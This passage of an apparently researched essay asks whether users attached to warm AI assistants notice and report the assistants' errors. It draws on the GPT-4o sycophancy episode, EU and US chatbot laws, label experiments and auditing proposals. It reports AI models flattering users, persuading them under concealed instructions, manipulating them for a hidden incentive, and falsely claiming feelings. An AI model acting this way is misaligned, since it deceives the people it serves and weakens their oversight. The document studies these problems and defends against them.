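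The history of GPT-4o partly supports this interpretation. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the model's sycophancy in April, yet protesters persuaded the company to bring GPT-4o back in August. OpenAI later said that GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, but it kept the older model available to subscribers until February 2026. Users' attachment may therefore have made it harder for the company to act on a fault it already knew about, rather than harder for users to notice or report it.

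However, the protesters wanted back a different version from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. It was still somewhat sycophantic, but so were its competitors. Someone can also know that an assistant flatters people and still want it for writing fiction. Wu's categories of reasons don't record whether protesters had noticed the flattery, denied it or accepted it as a drawback.

The April complaints support a more favourable view of users, who noticed the fault within days, described it more clearly than OpenAI's expert testers had, and helped get it corrected. Many of those who protested later also had reasonable grounds. For example, the change had disrupted their business, they had no equivalent model, or they had lost something they had paid for. It would be unfair to dismiss these objections because other protesters were grieving.

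The two views are compatible, because the people who complained in April and those who protested in August may have been different people. Even the same person could dislike crude flattery and miss a warm assistant. Both times, users reacted to something unpleasant, first embarrassingly excessive praise and then the loss of a familiar companion. Neither case shows that users would report a fault they enjoyed, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that they often would not.

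The protests also affected later models. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If the users who miss warmth are the most vocal, a company may keep adding it, even though training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. After April 2025, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. But these volunteers may be more enthusiastic than ordinary users, and so less likely to object to flattery.

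OpenAI may have the data to test more directly whether attached users are less critical. It could identify people who kept choosing GPT-4o after August 2025 and check how they rated the flattering update during the few days it was in use. If attached users are less critical, this group should have given the update fewer thumbs-down than other people who used ChatGPT as often and for similar purposes. Repeatedly choosing GPT-4o is only a rough sign of attachment, so OpenAI would also need to ask some of these people why they kept using it.

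## Laws and company policies that count on alert users

Users noticed that OpenAI's April 2025 update had made ChatGPT too flattering, although nobody had asked them to look for faults. Lawmakers and AI companies often count on similar alertness. Some rules require an organisation to assign someone to monitor an AI system, while others give users information and leave them to decide what to do with it.

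### The EU's rule on automation bias

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The system's maker must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

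Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's rule on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They cite an official estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A system can be classed as high-risk because it affects the safety of a regulated product, or because an organisation uses it in a sensitive area such as education, asylum or criminal proceedings. The classification does not depend on whether a system's design leads people to over-rely on it, so encouraging users to bond with it does not make a chatbot high-risk.

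Under the EU AI Act, a university that uses an AI system to score applications must appoint competent staff to oversee it, and the system's maker must help them guard against automation bias. An applicant who asks ChatGPT whether her essay is good enough has no such protection, because ChatGPT is not normally a high-risk system and the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

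The Act's duty to promote AI literacy doesn't cover her either. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires companies to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI on their behalf. It doesn't require them to teach their customers or to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The same amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to systems in sensitive areas from 2 December 2027 and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

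It is still unclear what a company must do to make overseers "aware". Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that makers will only add a notice saying that automation bias exists. Skitka's experiments with training suggest that awareness helps a little, but automation bias also depends on tiredness, workload and whether people must answer for their decisions. The employer controls most of these factors, but Article 14 places the duty to create awareness on the maker.

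The rule will also be hard to enforce. One wrong decision can't prove that an overseer was biased, and for many decisions nobody knows what the right answer would have been. Warnings can also make overseers so suspicious that they reject good recommendations. If the university's AI correctly recommends an applicant and a wary member of staff overrules it, the applicant loses her place. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may accept such human errors in order to keep people in charge. They want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both makers and employers responsible for reducing it.

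Human oversight can reassure people too much, even when it is well run. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people stop worrying about an AI system once a human is overseeing it.

### Rules that make chatbots identify themselves

For ordinary users, lawmakers have mostly relied on disclosure. The table compares three laws that are in force.

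| | Who must learn that the chatbot is an AI | Repeated reminders | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | All users, unless it is obvious | None | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors, and adults if a reasonable person would be misled | For known minors, at least every three hours | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, General Business Law Article 47 | All users of AI companions | At least every three hours | 5 November 2025 |

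The 2026 amendments gave some companies more time to mark AI-generated content but did not postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could fall within the definition, since people also use it for companionship.

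The law doesn't explain when a reasonable person would be misled. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies may want to disclose in any case, because people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Companies must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

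From July 2027, companies must report to the state each year, but only on their suicide-prevention procedures and how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports will not cover how often chatbots mislead people.

California added stricter rules for minors in September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The new chatbot law, which OpenAI supported, limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Time limits might prevent some attachment from forming, whereas a reminder leaves the user to deal with the attachment.

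In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that addressed attachment more directly. The draft would require companies to remind users that they are talking to an AI, particularly when users show signs of dependence, and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It would also bar companies from designing services with the goal of replacing human relationships.

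None of these disclosures tells a user that a particular answer may be wrong. They can help her notice errors only if remembering that she is talking to an AI makes her more critical.

### Whether a reminder restores scrutiny

In an opinion paper published in February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that compulsory reminders that a chatbot is not human may be useless or harmful. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they know that the chatbots have no human feelings. The laws assume that remembering this will make people bond less.

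Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, since they expect it not to judge or tease them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so reminding them that the chatbot isn't human could strengthen the bond. The reminder could also hurt a lonely person whose main source of support is the chatbot. The two researchers fear that in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

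They do not oppose all reminders. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and what wording works best. Their claim that users already know they are talking to a machine is well supported, but the idea that reminders strengthen attachment is more speculative because it combines findings from studies that did not test reminders. Their argument is about attachment and distress, and does not address whether a reminder would make anyone check an answer.

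Two experiments from 2026 address that question more directly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent label, based on the EU's design, saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

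People moved 12.6 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The data rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label probably had no larger effect because 98–99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so it gave them no new information. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

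The instructions did give people new information. Those who read them thought of more objections, found the chatbot more manipulative and rated it about five points colder out of 100. This fits Levine's view that people need a trigger to doubt a speaker, since a hidden motive is a better reason for doubt than the fact that it is a machine.

Disclosing intent would do less about ordinary mistakes, because when an assistant gives the wrong dose of a painkiller, there is no hidden aim to disclose. The experiment measured persuasion, not error detection, so people who read the instructions may have resisted true claims as well as false ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that a company could misdescribe its aims unless someone audits them.

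In the other experiment, which concerned flattery, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that took their side (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*). Some saw no banner, and some saw one that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Others saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of those warnings added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

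The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The warnings about flattery reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but did not significantly reduce their belief that they had been in the right or make them more willing to repair the relationship. The researchers conclude that warnings change what people think of an AI without changing its influence on them.

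This contrast is unclear because the two effects are nearly the same size. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's ability by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the drop in trust was statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a reduction of about 0.2 in people's belief that they were right. A safer conclusion is that the warnings had small effects at best. People who saw them also felt just as understood and cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that flattery may work through these feelings.

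A chatbot that says it is an AI might affect users more than a banner does. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people liked companion chatbots less and trusted their ability less when the chatbots described themselves as AI. Lower trust might lead people to check the chatbots' advice more, but the study did not measure this.

Participants in the two banner experiments had only just started using their chatbot. Attached users may react differently, but there is little reason to expect the banners to affect them more strongly, since followers of influencers can also recognise an advertisement without becoming more sceptical.

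### Measures that prompt checking

Designers can try to change how people handle an assistant's answers instead of reminding them what an assistant is. For example, designers can ask users to give their own answer first, show how uncertain the assistant is, or prompt users to consult another source.

Asking people to decide for themselves before they see an AI's answer gives them something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think?* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations from the AI did. However, the designs that reduced it most got the worst ratings from users, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others. A company competing for users has little reason to adopt a feature they dislike.

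A conversational assistant can also talk people out of their first answer, as it often did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule may have no first answer to give.

Showing uncertainty works better in such cases because it doesn't require the user to know anything. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

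An assistant's expressions of doubt are more useful when they concern answers that are wrong. Suppose 20 of its 100 answers are wrong, and it expresses doubt about 20 answers, 12 of them wrong and 8 right. A user who checks only those 20 can catch 12 errors. If the assistant had expressed doubt about 20 answers at random, the user could expect to catch four. In either case, the user may become too confident about the other 80 answers because the assistant seemed sure of them.

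Expressions of doubt from an assistant may especially suit attached users, because a user who trusts her assistant more than any banner might also believe it when it says it is unsure. This is only a hypothesis, but researchers could easily test it.

Prompts to consult a second source made no clear difference in the studies by Skitka and by Knor and colleagues, and a search can lead to a page that repeats the assistant's mistake. Teaching people about AI in advance may not help much either. Puppart and Aru (2025), cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

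Checking also takes time. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and checking an answer takes two minutes and exposes 60% of errors. A user who checks every answer will spend about 67 minutes for each error caught. That is worthwhile for advice about medicines but not for film trivia. Prompts to check that appear only when a mistake would be serious would waste less time, and users might be less likely to learn to ignore them.

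Interfaces can also point out manipulation while it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI agent with a hidden incentive, and some used an interface that exposed its tactics. Those people rated the agent's advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations lower, even after everyone had learned about the incentive. But trust in AI in general fell in both groups. People who become warier of all AI will reject more good advice as well as bad, so designers should check that such tools help users tell the two apart and do not just make them harder to convince.

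### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies can also try to control how their models respond to attached users. Anthropic's constitution, published in its current style in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to flatter people or encourage more use or reliance than is good for them.

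OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In October 2025, the company added guidance that ChatGPT should support people's connections with the wider world, even if they see it as a companion, and should avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. Under the Model Spec, models are also supposed to avoid sycophancy and to express uncertainty where it should affect what the user does.

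Both companies therefore accept warmth and try to limit dependence. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' use of companions, similarly recommends that chatbots be warm but honest about not being human. It adds that they should never express jealousy or distress when a user leaves, or imply that they have needs the user must meet. This might also make reporting easier, because users who don't feel responsible for an assistant's feelings have one less reason to hold back a complaint.

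Assistants do not always behave this way. *Generative Confidants* (2026) examined people's chats with generative AI about emotional matters and found that the AI repeatedly told 12 participants that it would always be there for them. It also claimed to have a presence or feelings, in one case writing "I feel this in my bones".

Even a model that followed these policies perfectly would protect users' scrutiny only indirectly. Anthropic's test of reflection works well for a user who wonders whether she spends too many evenings with Claude, but less well for factual errors, because she may sincerely endorse relying on Claude for tax advice without knowing how often that advice is wrong.

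### When trust in a warm assistant is reasonable

Warmth can also improve advice, because people who feel safe with an assistant may tell it more. The woman who asks about painkillers might mention that she drinks heavily, or that she has already taken a cold remedy containing the same drug. If she kept this from a curt assistant, it could give her worse advice even if it were slightly more accurate about standard doses.

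Feeling supported is also valuable in itself. *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* reports that, according to reviews, mental health chatbots seem mainly to help people stay engaged, cope and get short-term relief from symptoms. The article warns against presenting the chatbots as substitutes for psychotherapy, but short-term relief matters to someone who is awake at three in the morning with nobody to call. A warm manner can even help an assistant correct people, since participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues judged criticism less harshly when its tone was friendly.

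Users are also not at fault for leaving some answers unchecked. People rarely check what a good pharmacist tells them, and they would get little done if they did. If the assistant in the earlier example were wrong once in 1,000 answers instead of once in 20, a user who checked everything would spend about 56 hours checking for each error she caught. She could reasonably stop checking routine answers, and any fondness she had for the assistant would do little harm.

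In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue that whether such trust is justified depends on competence and alignment. A competent assistant can do what the user relies on it for. Alignment requires that both the assistant and its developer have suitable motives and incentives, because a user who trusts an assistant also trusts the company that can change it. On this view, the aim is for users to trust the assistant and its developer as much as they deserve, which sometimes means trusting them more.

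Users can't easily see either quality. They often never learn whether past advice was right, and they can't inspect how a company trained its model or what it rewards. A friendly manner doesn't help them judge, because a company can give a poor assistant the same manner as a good one.

Anthropic's constitution addresses part of this problem. It allows for people relying on sources they can't check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but only if the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to that reliability. Attachment could break the second condition even while the assistant is reliable. A user would be right to trust it today, but would keep trusting it if it got worse.

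Manzini and colleagues propose gathering evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and third-party oversight, so that users do not have to solve the problem alone. Users could then rely on other people's checks, as they do when they take a medicine that a regulator has approved.

### Moving error detection to independent testers

An auditor who asks an assistant thousands of questions knows the right answers in advance and does not become attached to it. Warmth training raised GPT-4o's error rate on plain questions from 8.2% to 12.2%. If an update had the same effect on an assistant, an auditor would need to ask each version about 900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Users might never notice it, since each would see only a few more errors, spread over many conversations.

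EU law provides for some independent testing. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It must arrange tests of these systems before they go on sale only if they are high-risk and the Act requires an outside body to assess them. A general assistant used for personal advice will usually fall outside this requirement, as well as outside Article 14.

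The AI Office can also act on complaints, so regulators still depend partly on people noticing that something is wrong. If attached users complain less, the Office is less likely to learn of problems that mainly affect them.

Audits can also miss faults. OpenAI missed its model's flattery in April 2025 because none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery, and an outside auditor could make the same mistake. Tests with known answers work well for questions about drug doses but not for questions about whether to forgive a brother. Some faults also appear only after hours of conversation with a particular person. Auditors can imitate such conversations with simulated users, as Pulipaka and colleagues did, but these simulations can't show whether the assistant has misjudged a real user's sister.

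Auditors could test the users as well as the assistant. A company that relies on users to catch errors could plant harmless errors, with users' consent, and publish how many they notice and report. If it gave separate figures for new users and for those who say they would miss the assistant, regulators could see whether attached users catch fewer errors. They could then require more testing of the assistant where users catch too few.
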